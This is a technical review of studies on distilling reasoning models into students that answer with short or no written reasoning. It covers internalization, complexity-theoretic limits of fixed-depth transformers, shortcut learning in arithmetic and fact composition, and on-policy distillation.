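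GPT-2 Small, trained to skip its reasoning, scored 95% on multiplying two five-digit numbers, 95% on seven-digit numbers and 99% on nine-digit numbers. The same model trained only on questions and answers scored 1%, 0% and 0%. On 11-digit numbers, a model that still wrote out part of its reasoning could get over 70% right at four times the speed of writing it all out, but accuracy fell to zero when it wrote out none.

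GSM8K was harder, as the table shows. All scores in the first two columns are for bare answers, with a median length of two tokens.

| Model | Trained on answers only | Stepwise internalization | Full written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

The method closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between answering directly and writing out the steps for GPT-2 Small, 43% for Mistral and only 7% for Phi-3. Deng and colleagues emphasise Mistral, which beat GPT-4's 44% accuracy when answering directly. The Phi-3 result deserves as much attention, because it suggests that a model can be good at written reasoning and still learn to do very little of it without writing the steps.

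All of these tests were in distribution. The multiplication models can't have memorized their answers, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers and training used 808,000 of them. But a model trained on nine-digit numbers was tested only on nine-digit numbers, so the results don't show whether it could multiply an eight-digit number by a nine-digit one. A person who knows long multiplication can do both with the same method. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) reports that internalized reasoning generalizes poorly outside the training distribution, and cites similar observations by Lin and colleagues (2025) on arithmetic with language models. High accuracy at one number length also doesn't show what the network computes in place of the deleted digits. Finding that out requires an analysis of its internal states.

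### Staged deletion on competition mathematics

Every nine-digit multiplication trace lists the same partial products in the same order, and the GSM8K traces that Deng and colleagues used had a median length of about 20 tokens. Modern reasoning traces are much longer and far less regular. In *When Internalization Fails*, Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tested whether staged deletion still works on them. They collected traces from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on competition-level problems from NuminaMath 1.5, and trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to solve the problems with less text.

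The study compared three approaches. The first let the student reason normally and cut off its trace after a fixed number of tokens. The second followed Deng and colleagues in progressively shortening the teacher's trace during training. The third trained the student on a shorter text from the start. The study measured each approach's accuracy against the total number of tokens the student wrote, including those after the trace.

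Staged deletion helped little. Heddaya and colleagues attribute this to the length and diversity of the traces, which seems right. The tenth token in a multiplication trace always plays the same part in the calculation, so the student can learn to do that part internally, but in a DeepSeek-R1 trace it might be part of a restatement of the problem or a first guess. The schedule is also impractical for traces this long. Deleting a 10,000-token trace at eight tokens per pass would take 1,250 passes through the data, and faster deletion had already hurt accuracy on multiplication.

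Cutting off the reasoning trace of a student trained by ordinary fine-tuning also shortened the output less than expected, because the student wrote more after the cut. Some of the reasoning had moved into the answer, as it does in hybrid models with thinking switched off.

Of the shortened targets, post-think gave the best tradeoff between accuracy and length. Post-think is Heddaya and colleagues' term for the text the teacher writes for the user after it finishes thinking. In the pencil example, this would be the two-sentence explanation that ends with 350. Post-think also beat generic summaries of the trace at the same token budget. A student trained on it writes a short worked solution rather than a bare answer. The training and test problems were all competition mathematics, so the ranking of targets may not hold for other subjects.

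### Imitating a finished answer

Training a model on the answers a reasoning model writes after thinking is appealing because developers can collect such answers in bulk and the student model needs no special machinery. In *Leveraging Reasoning Model Answers to Enhance Non-Reasoning Model Capability*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gathered about 1.3 million questions covering mathematics, code, science, general knowledge and instruction following, and fine-tuned four copies of Qwen2.5-32B, each on a different set of answers. The four sets were the original answers from the public datasets, DeepSeek-R1's answers with the reasoning trace removed, DeepSeek-R1's answers preceded by a summary of the trace, and answers from DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write a separate trace.

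| Training answers | GPQA-Diamond (science) | GSM8K (maths) | MMLU (exam questions) | HumanEval (code) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original datasets | 34.3 | 83.7 | 82.5 | 80.5 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, answer only | 40.3 | 92.2 | 82.5 | 90.9 | 76.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, summary and answer | 47.7 | 91.4 | 81.0 | 86.0 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.9 | 90.2 | 70.1 | 90.9 | 76.6 |

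Training on DeepSeek-R1's answers gave equal or better results than training on the original answers on all five benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3's answers did about as well as R1's on maths, code and instruction following, much better on graduate-level science, and much worse on MMLU. Most of the gain over the original datasets could therefore come from using a stronger teacher, whether or not that teacher reasoned first.

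Adding a summary of the trace raised the science score by seven points and cut the instruction-following score by almost 16. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suspect that the altered answer format interfered with instruction following. They also write that the answer-only student did slightly worse than the baseline on two chat benchmarks, but in their figures its score rose on one (AlignBench, from 6.2 to 6.9) and fell by only 0.1 on the other.

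These students gave worked solutions of whatever length they had learned, up to a limit of 16,384 tokens. The results include no token counts and don't separate familiar benchmarks from unfamiliar ones. The 1.3 million training questions came from so many public collections that it would be hard to say which benchmarks, if any, were out of distribution.

A smaller student can get less from such compact answers. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation*, compared two 32B teachers built on the same base model, one an ordinary instruction-following model and the other a reasoning model. They had the reasoning model produce several kinds of text:

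- a full trace with its solution;
- a trace written under a ban on words such as "wait" and "alternatively";
- only the solution that followed a full trace;
- a solution written with no thinking, which they obtained by inserting a line stating that the thinking was already finished.

That last trick works surprisingly well on reasoning models. On the harder problems in MATH, a large set of competition-style questions, models answering this way beat their ordinary counterparts by up to seven points, with only slightly longer outputs. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning models have an internal ability they can use without writing out their reasoning. However, the reasoning models had also received extra training, and they were still writing visible solutions.

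The students didn't benefit in the same way. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 6,445 MATH problems that the teachers had solved in every mode, then tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. The student averaged 26.7% when it learned from the ordinary teacher, 23.4% from no-thinking solutions, 21.4% from solutions following a trace, and 20.1% from full traces. The order was the same when they started from the instruction-tuned version of the student. They conclude that full traces are too complex for a small model to imitate, while the compact solutions leave out too much for it to learn from.

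This seems to conflict with the finding that post-think text is the best short target, but the two studies compared different targets. Heddaya and colleagues compared only shortened targets from reasoning models, using a 7B student. Jiang and colleagues also included solutions from a teacher that never wrote a long trace, which worked better. The science scores of the DeepSeek-V3 student fit this pattern. An ordinary teacher writes its solution without a trace, so the solution may include steps that a reasoning model works out in its trace and omits from its final answer.

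Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues add some support in *Distilling the Essence* (2025). They varied which parts of the teacher's output the student trained on, and found that training on the reasoning trace alone could be enough when the trace already covered the information in the question and answer. If the trace holds most of what there is to learn, a student trained only on the polished solution misses much of it.

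Most of Jiang and colleagues' benchmarks are harder than the training data. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and maths questions, the ordinary teacher's student still did better than the no-thinking teacher's, scoring 24.6% against 20.1%. The AIME scores are too low for a useful comparison, since all of the Qwen2.5-3B students scored between 1% and 6%, or fewer than two problems on average. The student trained on full traces did best on AIME 2025, with 3.75%, but this is only a hint that written reasoning matters more on hard problems. To address the weaknesses of no-thinking data, Jiang and colleagues propose training in two stages, first on a mixture of ordinary and no-thinking solutions and then on pruned traces. They report that this beats training on any single kind of text, but the finished student writes out its reasoning again.

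### Learning to answer from part of a trace

Ordinary models can often finish a solution that a reasoning model has begun. Jiang and colleagues gave an ordinary model more and more of a successful reasoning trace until it solved the problem. It needed a median of 33% of the trace for the easier MATH problems and 61% for the harder ones. A student model could perhaps learn to solve them with less of the trace.

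Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, train a model to answer from only part of a reasoning trace. A frozen teacher reads a question, writes a full trace and gives an answer. The student, a copy of the same model, gets the question and the first part of that trace, with the fraction chosen at random between 0 and 1. Training minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q)$ over the answer tokens alone, where $p$ is the teacher's probabilities after the full trace and $q$ is the student's after the partial one. The full trace is the privileged context, and the objective does not reward the student for writing a shorter one.

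In testing, the student writes its own trace up to a fixed budget. The evaluation program then closes the trace and allows up to 200 more tokens for an answer. The smallest budget was 32 tokens, so these are tests of shortened traces. The budgets don't count the answer tokens, which matters because Heddaya and colleagues' students wrote more after their traces were cut.

The method works well on familiar questions when the token budget is small. Qwen3-4B, trained and tested on GSM8K, improved in accuracy from 26.3% to 63.5% with 128 tokens of reasoning and from 54.7% to 86.3% with 256. With 8,192 tokens, its accuracy fell by about one point, and its reasoning for correct answers averaged 247 tokens, down from 783. In one sample problem, about sharing lollipops, the original model checks its subtraction and then checks for anything it missed, while the trained model skips both checks.

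Silvestri and Cetin also tested the GSM8K-trained model on MATH500, Dolci (a difficult maths collection) and Countdown (a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target). The table compares this model with the untouched model and with students trained on the same kind of problem as each test.

| Test and trace budget | Untouched Qwen3-4B | Trained on the same kind of problem | Trained on GSM8K |
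|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 64 tokens | 13.5% | 28.1% | 15.5% |
| Countdown, 8,192 tokens | 84.9% | 81.3% | 82.9% |
| MATH500, 512 tokens | 45.4% | 58.0% | 58.8% |
| MATH500, 8,192 tokens | 91.4% | 91.2% | 86.2% |
| Dolci, 512 tokens | 11.5% | 15.5% | 14.8% |
| Dolci, 8,192 tokens | 34.2% | 24.2% | 39.3% |

With small budgets, the gain carried over fully from grade-school to competition-style maths but hardly at all to Countdown. Silvestri and Cetin say it generalizes well across kinds of question, which fits the maths results but overstates the Countdown result. They also chose the model for these tests by its average score on the same evaluation sets, which biases the comparison in its favor.

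The MATH500 result at the full token budget is more worrying. The GSM8K-trained model got 69 of the 500 problems wrong, compared with 43 for the untouched model, even though both could use up to 8,192 tokens. The GSM8K-trained model's traces for correct answers averaged only 1,216 tokens, compared with 1,570 for the student trained on MATH problems, which lost almost no accuracy. Most likely, the model learned from easy questions how much reasoning is enough and applied the same standard to harder ones.

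On Dolci, though, the same model gained five points at full budget, while the student trained on Dolci lost ten. A ten-point loss is not trivial, although Silvestri and Cetin call the differences at large budgets trivial and task-dependent. The untouched model's traces on Dolci averaged 6,915 tokens even for correct answers, so many of its attempts probably ran out of tokens. Somewhat shorter traces would then help the model finish, but the Dolci-trained student, at 3,328 tokens, may have shortened its traces too much.

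Another model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, rose from 56.2% to 87.8% on MATH500 at full budget after training only on Countdown, a number puzzle. That was more than twice the gain it got from training on MATH problems. Countdown is very unlikely to have taught it that much competition mathematics. The training may instead have fixed a problem such as failing to finish or to format answers properly, in which case it let the model use an ability it already had.

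### How far from the training data these tests went

On problems like those in its training data, a model trained by imitation can answer very accurately without writing out its reasoning if the task is regular and there are enough examples, as with nine-digit multiplication. Imitation also works when the slow method mainly reframes the question. On varied mathematics problems, the student models that did well still wrote out a worked solution or a shorter reasoning trace.

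The tests outside the training distribution don't include the hardest case, a bare answer to an unfamiliar problem that needs several steps of calculation. Yu and colleagues' student gave bare answers on new material, but its task was to choose between two responses. Jiang and colleagues' students wrote solutions and Silvestri and Cetin's wrote traces, rather than bare answers. Kalwar and colleagues came closest to the missing test with a fine-tuned graph-colouring student. After very repetitive training, its bare answers were mostly wrong on harder graphs. A better experiment would take a model that scores 99% at multiplying numbers of one length and test it on other lengths, alongside a model that still writes its steps.

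None of these studies measured calibration either, although Yu and colleagues' procedure gives reason to worry about it. If the teacher gives the same answer to one question in all ten samples, but agrees on an answer to another in only six, the split vote suggests that the second answer is less certain. Fine-tuning presents both to the student as equally certain. In the GSM8K training set, 43% of the answers presented this way were wrong.

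## What can be computed without written steps, and the shortcuts learned instead

A model that answers without written reasoning can fail on an unfamiliar question because its network is too shallow to do the whole calculation at once, however it was trained. It can also fail because it learned a shortcut that works on familiar questions instead of the method its teacher wrote out. Researchers have studied both problems with proofs and with experiments on mostly small models whose training data they controlled closely. In these experiments, the models that skipped their steps gave only the answer.

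### How much fits into one pass

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which pass every token once through a stack of layers. In each layer, the network gathers information from earlier tokens, a process called attention, and transforms the result. The layers run in sequence, but each layer handles all the tokens of the question in parallel, so a longer question adds parallel work but no sequential steps.

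Writing out reasoning lets a model compute more steps in sequence, because each token it writes becomes input to the first layer on the next pass. A 30-layer model that writes 100 tokens before its answer runs about 3,000 layers in sequence, although only the written token carries over from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of the next.

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row. Someone swaps the cups in places 1 and 2, then 2 and 4, then 1 and 5, then 3 and 4. A model that writes its steps can record the row after each swap: BACDE, BDCAE, EDCAB, EDACB. Each row depends only on the previous row and one swap, so the work per row is the same for 4 swaps as for 4,000.

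A model that writes only the final row has to combine all the swaps inside the network. Rather than handling one swap per layer, it could merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the resulting rearrangements in pairs, and so on. Each round halves the list, so 1,000 swaps need 10 rounds. But longer lists need more rounds, and the number of layers is fixed. Some long lists are easier, such as a list of numbers to be added and divided by 7 to find the remainder. The order of the numbers doesn't matter, so the network can count in parallel how often each one occurs.

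In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on both kinds of task. In their version of the cup problem, each move could rearrange five objects in any way. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, no better than guessing one number out of five. Models that wrote the arrangement after each move solved the task.

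They also trained models to predict the intermediate arrangements while reading the moves, without feeding those predictions back in as text. These models got the same intermediate results in training as the ones that wrote their steps, but they still didn't solve the task well. The same kind of training did work on remainders, for lists of moderate length. The failure on arrangements means that, in distillation, a student can learn from every step of a trace and still lack the layers to do the same work without writing.

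### What the proofs establish

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input. The most important class here is TC⁰, the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, if the gates can take majority votes and their number grows no faster than a power of the input length. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) start from earlier proofs that a transformer can't solve anything outside TC⁰ without writing intermediate steps, then work out what more it can solve by writing them.

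| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About log n | Nothing outside L, the problems that need working memory of only about log n |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, such as tracking the cups |
| Up to a power of n | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a power of n |

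A finite-state machine reads one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Such a machine can track a row of five cups because the row has only 120 possible arrangements. Most complexity theorists believe that this problem lies outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can track the cups through lists of every length without written steps. Merrill and Sabharwal didn't find any concrete problem for which about log n written steps would help.

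The proofs concern idealised transformers whose numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text. To prove what written steps make possible, Merrill and Sabharwal also changed the architecture slightly. In their version, attention spreads evenly over the tokens it selects and excludes the current token, and each layer can normalise a chosen part of its input. The limits on what transformers can do hold with or without these changes.

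Li and colleagues prove that a transformer can run any circuit of T logic gates by writing one token per gate, as long as T grows no faster than a power of the input length. At each step, the transformer looks up the values of the next gate's inputs, then computes and writes the output. Its numerical precision can stay constant as the input gets longer. However, the construction uses a different transformer for each input length, with the circuit's wiring built into the position encodings. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not whether training would find them.

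They also prove that a very short trace adds little. A trace of log₂ n bits has only n possible versions, so a wide, shallow circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. The same argument covers traces of any fixed length, so on long enough problems, a student that always stops after 300 tokens has the same kind of limit as one that writes only its answer. The content of the tokens matters too. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model wrote only dots, which carry no results forward. It wrote as many dots as the solution needed tokens and did no better than when it answered directly.

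"Long enough" could mean very long, though, and competition problems are short, so none of these theorems rules out a direct answer to an AIME question. A model also won't necessarily learn a task just because the task is in TC⁰. Multiplication of whole numbers is in TC⁰, according to a 2001 proof that Li and colleagues cite, so a fixed number of layers can be enough. Deng and colleagues' success with stepwise internalization shows that GPT-2 Small had enough layers for long multiplication, so its failure after training on answers alone was a failure to learn.

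### Reusing familiar steps

Suppose a model has learned to translate English into French and French into German, but has never had an English–German pair in training. If it writes the French sentence first, it needs only the two translations it has learned. If it has to write the German at once, it needs a mapping for which it had no examples. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* uses this example to introduce a bound on the error of a model that writes its steps. In simplified form, it is

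$$R_{\text{task}} \le C k\left[\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i^{*} + \tilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac{T}{n}}\right)\right].$$

Here $R_{\text{task}}$ is the average loss on the final answer to the unfamiliar task, $T$ is the number of steps in that task, $n$ is the number of training examples for each step, and $k$ is the number of tokens per step. $R_i^{*}$ is the loss at step $i$ of the best predictor the model could have learned, and $C$ is a constant. The symbol $\tilde O$ omits further constants and logarithms, including those that depend on network size.

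The $\sqrt{T/n}$ term is the error due to learning from a limited number of examples. Going from 3 steps to 12 doubles it, and quadrupling the examples per step halves it. It grows more slowly than the number of steps because examples of every step train the same predictor. If the total number of examples is fixed, however, it grows in proportion to the number of steps, because more steps leave fewer examples for each.

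The sum of step losses is less reassuring, because it can grow in proportion to $T$. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes nine steps without an error 91% of the time. At 95% per step, this falls to 63%. The proof counts any wrong step as a failure, even if a later step corrects it.

The bound also requires the steps of the new task to look like the steps in training, and it adds a penalty for each step that doesn't. There is no matching bound for a direct-answer model. The argument is only that, without examples of the whole task, there is no data to estimate how well a direct mapping works. This explains well why written steps help, but it doesn't prove that a direct model must fail.

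The paper's main experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to apply chains of operations to strings of Greek letters. The five operations were reversing the string, swapping symbols in fixed pairs, doubling every symbol, removing repeats, and moving the first symbol to the end. One version of the model wrote the string after every operation, and another wrote only the final string.

| Training chains and output | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
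|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations, steps written | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Single operations, bare answer | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Three operations, steps written | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three operations, bare answer | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

After training on three-step chains, the model that wrote its steps kept 80% of its three-step accuracy on nine-step chains, while the model that gave only the answer kept 7%. Replacing some of the three-step training chains with five-step ones raised the nine-step score to 90.4% with written steps, but only to 5.7% without them.

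Even with written steps, accuracy fell faster than it would have with a constant error rate per step. If the model had kept its error rate from three-step chains, it would have solved about 98% of the nine-step ones. One likely reason it did worse is that one of the operations doubles every symbol, so strings grow longer over a long chain. This makes the later steps a little unfamiliar, and the bound adds a penalty for unfamiliar steps.

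In another test, the model normally wrote the remaining operations, the current input and the output at each step. Leaving out the remaining operations and the input cut average accuracy on seven-step chains from 85.4% to 67.6%. A shortened trace can therefore become less reliable on longer problems, even if it keeps every result, because it drops information that later steps need.

The bare-answer models trained only on final answers, so they were at a disadvantage to distilled students, which also learn from the intermediate strings. A comparison on GSM8K has the same limitation. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B on 30,000 maths examples gave 79.2% with written steps and 19.4% without. When the topics, complexity and answer sizes of the training examples were changed, the model with written steps stayed between 78.6% and 79.5%, but no bare-answer model was tested this way.

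### Shortcuts in arithmetic

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that the same network could learn either a step-by-step method or a shortcut, depending on the order of the information in its training problems. Lin and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on problems of one to five steps, such as "a = 1 + 2, s = 3 − a, what is s?" All arithmetic was modulo 23, so results wrapped around after 22. To stop the model from recalling intermediate results, they removed test problems whose calculations up to some later step had also appeared in training.

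When the equations always came in the order of the calculation, the model got 100% right on problems of familiar length. Without writing out its steps, it also got 99% right on six-step problems and nearly 90% on seven-step problems, both longer than any in training. A direct-answer model can therefore generalize in at least this limited way.

Lin and colleagues then looked for the calculation inside the network. They ran the model on one problem and replaced parts of its internal state with those from a slightly different problem to see which replacements changed the answer. The states that mattered formed a diagonal path, with each step's result appearing near the end of its equation and feeding the next step in higher layers. The model failed completely when they limited its attention to the current equation, but accuracy recovered quickly when attention could also reach the previous one.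 Both results fit the model working through the problem one step at a time.

A second model was trained on the same problems with the equations shuffled. It solved 37 to 43% of five-step problems, depending on the order of the equations in the test. Its accuracy on these problems fell from 90 to 92% when no variable came after a minus sign to 9 to 20% when one did. When four did, it got 2 to 3%, slightly below the 4% expected from guessing among 23 numbers.

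This pattern suggests a shortcut. Take a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3 and c = 4 + b. A model can get c by chaining the numbers with their signs, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, without calculating a or b. If the middle equation is b = 3 − a, chaining the numbers as they appear gives the wrong answer, because the minus sign applies to everything inside a. The right sum is 3 − 6 − 2 + 4 = −1, or 22 modulo 23. The accuracy of the model trained on ordered equations changed only slightly when variables came after minus signs, even on seven-step problems.

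The shortcut failed on problems of familiar length from the same generator that produced the training data. The direct model would have scored above 90% on a test without subtracted variables, so its reliability depended on a feature that a researcher could easily overlook when choosing a test set.

The successful model's method wasn't fully general either. In ordered problems, each variable comes from the equation just before it, so the model never has to search for where a variable got its value. Lin and colleagues count this as a kind of shortcut too, which seems a little harsh, since the model does calculate the intermediate values. Still, its score of 90% on problems with seven ordered steps is weak evidence of how well it would handle problems in which the order varies.

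They also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, all from 2024, instructing them to answer three-step problems directly. As the number of subtracted variables rose from zero to two, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30%. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. A model that calculated every step in turn would probably do worse on the nine-step problems, so the shortcut explanation is plausible. But this evidence comes from accuracy alone, and none of these models had been trained to skip a reasoning trace.

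### Facts in the wrong layers

Models can fail for a different reason on questions that combine facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied questions such as when Barack's wife was born. A model can answer this by combining "Barack's wife is Michelle" with "Michelle was born in 1964". They generated 2,000 artificial entities with 20 facts each and trained an 8-layer transformer to complete both single facts and combined ones.

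Wang and colleagues included every fact in the training set. For 95% of the facts, they also included many combinations and held back others for an in-distribution test. The remaining 5% never appeared in a combination during training, so the researchers used combinations of these facts for the out-of-distribution test. Since the model had learned those facts individually, this test measured only whether it could combine them.

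The model fitted its training set after about 14,000 updates, when its accuracy on the familiar test was still no higher than 9.2%. After about 50 times as many updates, that accuracy was almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking". But accuracy on the out-of-distribution test stayed at zero, even after 2 million updates.

Wang and colleagues traced the calculation through the layers. The lower layers looked up the first fact, Barack's wife, and the upper layers looked up the second, Michelle's birth year. Information only moves upward within a pass, so the upper layers needed their own copy of any fact that could come second. Training rewarded storing a copy there only if the fact had come second in a training example. As a result, some facts were stored only in the lower layers, where the model couldn't use them for the second half of a question.

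Neither adding more combined examples per single fact nor enlarging the whole dataset at the same ratio lifted the out-of-distribution score above zero. Raising the ratio did make the model generalize much faster on the familiar test. With 18 combined examples per fact, it reached 96.7% before it had finished fitting the training set. Enlarging the dataset at the same ratio had no such effect.

The same kind of transformer did generalize out of distribution when it had to compare an attribute of two entities. That fits the explanation, because the model can look up both facts in the same layers and so probably doesn't need a second copy of them. A direct-answer model may therefore be reliable on one kind of unfamiliar question and useless on another, even when both require two facts.

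Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same setup in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* to test the effect of written steps. One model predicted only the final entity, while the other first wrote the middle entity, Michelle in the example. Both did well on familiar combinations of facts. On combinations of facts that had appeared only separately in training, the direct model failed and the model that wrote the middle entity was nearly perfect.

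Wang and colleagues' account explains why a single written token made such a difference. Once the middle entity is in the text, the next pass can look up the second fact in the lower layers, where every fact already has a copy. This suggests that shortened traces and short worked solutions may preserve much of the benefit of written reasoning if they include a few well-chosen intermediate results.

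Storing facts inside the network also has advantages. Wang and colleagues built a comparison task that required searching through a very large number of facts. A transformer trained long after it had fit its data was nearly perfect, while GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini-1.5-Pro, which had to work from facts supplied as text, did badly with every prompting style tested.

### A real procedure for multiplication

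The strongest evidence that a direct-answer model can learn a proper method comes from multiplication. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) used stepwise internalization to train a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers, and it got 100% right without writing any steps. The same network scored below 1% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers, as did a 12-layer version.

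Let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at zero. Each digit $c_k$ of the product depends on a running total $\hat c_k$, which adds the relevant digit products to the carry $r_{k-1}$ from the previous place:

$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat c_k}{10} \right\rfloor.$$

For 12 × 34, the units give 2 × 4 = 8. The tens give 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the tens digit is 0 and 1 is carried. The hundreds give 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the product is 408. In a four-digit multiplication, the middle digits are the hardest because they combine the most products and depend on carries from earlier places.

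Bai and colleagues found these operations inside the internalized model. In the first layer, each attention head (one of several parallel attention units) picked out a pair of digits, and the network stored information about their product at that position in the text. When the model produced a digit of the answer, second-layer heads read from the positions that held the products it needed. A linear formula recovered the running total from the internalized model's states with much smaller errors than from the fine-tuned model's. Changing an input digit in the internalized model affected the output digits that depend on it, while some of these effects were missing in the fine-tuned model.

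With ordinary fine-tuning, the model quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right, but never the four in between. Bai and colleagues then trained it to predict the running total from its internal states as an extra task, which brought accuracy to 100% without any written steps in the training data. The network had lacked a training signal for the intermediate values. This supports Deng and colleagues' approach and means that results from models that learned from answers alone may understate what a student can learn from traces.

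It is less clear how hard the task is without such help. Bai and colleagues mention earlier work in which a model with 2 billion parameters levelled off at 95% after fine-tuning, so it mostly succeeded. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication requires links between distant digits only because numbers are customarily written in a single line. When the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, a model with 321 parameters can multiply by repeatedly applying a local rule. But the repetition gives that model sequential steps, so it isn't doing the work in one fixed pass.

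Even when a model learns a real procedure, that procedure can be tied to the training format. In Bai and colleagues' two-layer model, each of certain attention heads attends to particular digit positions, and the network stores the products of a four-digit by four-digit problem in particular places. A fifth digit would add products that the model has not learned a place to store, so there is little reason to expect it to multiply five-digit numbers.

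### Written reasoning breaks too

Zhao and colleagues' experiments with letter strings showed that written steps don't guarantee transfer to new problems. In one case, models trained on three of the four ordered pairs of two operations were tested on the fourth, a rotation followed by another rotation. They wrote the intermediate string correctly every time but almost never gave the right answer. Zhao and colleagues argue that the models were copying the most similar sequence from training. Adding a share of examples of the new pair, about 0.015%, was enough for the models to learn it quickly.

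Written steps probably worked better in the Greek-letter and two-fact experiments than in Zhao and colleagues' because the models were trained differently. Yao and colleagues' model had learned each fact separately, and the Greek-letter models started from a pretrained network. Zhao and colleagues' models were trained from scratch, and only on pairs of operations, so their training did little to encourage learning each operation as a separate step that could follow any other.

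Their experiments don't include a direct-answer model, so evidence on whether skipping the steps makes brittleness worse has to come from other experiments. In the two-fact experiments, models failed without writing the middle entity and were nearly perfect when they wrote it. On nine-step Greek-letter chains, the bare-answer model lost 93% of its three-step accuracy, while the model with written steps lost 20%. Kalwar and colleagues' graph-colouring results showed a similar pattern. On harder graphs, Qwen3-4B lost about half its accuracy with its trace, while the fine-tuned student with bare answers lost almost nine-tenths.

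Lin and colleagues' ordered-equation model is the main exception, losing only about ten points on problems two steps longer than those in its training data. So the extra loss from skipping the steps looks small when the new problem extends a very regular pattern, but it can be total when the problem needs stored knowledge in a place where training never put it.

### From small models to large ones

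The models that researchers trained from scratch are shallow, and their training data is unlike ordinary text. In Wang and colleagues' training data, the out-of-distribution facts appeared only as isolated statements. A large model's training data will include a well-known fact in many contexts, and some of these probably use it as the second half of an argument. Large models should therefore fail more often on obscure facts and unusual combinations than on familiar ones.

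Larger networks also have more layers, so they can do more dependent steps before answering. The extra layers don't remove the limit on serial problems. They also don't ensure that a network learns a step-by-step method, as the 12-layer model's failure on multiplication shows. Wang and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer training updates but generalized in the same way, although they tested this only at a modest scale.

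The effect of training time is also uncertain. The two-fact model seemed only to memorize until it had trained for many times longer than it took to fit its data. Lin and colleagues report that more data didn't fix the problem with subtracted variables, but that much longer training might have. Fine-tuning to remove a reasoning trace usually lasts for only a few passes through the data, so the early, less general behaviour may be more relevant to student models used in practice.

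The Greek-letter experiment is closer to practice because it used a pretrained 4-billion-parameter model, and the model's accuracy without written steps still collapsed on longer chains. But that model learned from answers alone. Bai and colleagues' internalized model did learn from traces, but it was a two-layer network working on problems of one size. To find out how much distillation can reduce the drop in accuracy, researchers would have to train a pretrained model on full traces, remove them by internalization, and compare it on the longer chains with a copy that still writes its steps.

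## Training on the student's own attempts

A student that learns from fixed text gets no practice at continuing after its own mistakes. Suppose every training solution to the pencil problem contains "17 × 24 = 408", so the student only practises later steps that start from 408. In use, the student may write 398 and continue from a line that never appeared in its training text. Its next step is more likely to be wrong, and the errors can build up. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a mismatch between the text a model trains on and the text it produces in use.

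On-policy distillation removes the mismatch by having the student write the training text. The teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token at every position in each attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares the training methods to ways of learning chess. Copying a teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, whose positions a beginner rarely reaches. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of your moves.

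Agarwal and colleagues tested on-policy distillation on Google's small T5 models, with students of 77 million to 800 million parameters and a teacher of about 3 billion. On arithmetic problems, the students improved 1.9 times as much as they did with the usual distillation methods. The method can also require far fewer training prompts. Thinking Machines fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 400,000 teacher solutions, and it scored 60% on AIME24. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% with about 77,000 more prompts. They extrapolated that reaching 70% through further fine-tuning would have taken about 2 million prompts in total.

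That model wrote full reasoning traces, where practice at recovering from mistakes should help most, because a model that writes 5,000 tokens has many chances to go wrong and then recover. On-policy training loses much of its advantage when the model writes only a bare answer such as "350", because there is almost no earlier text to recover from.

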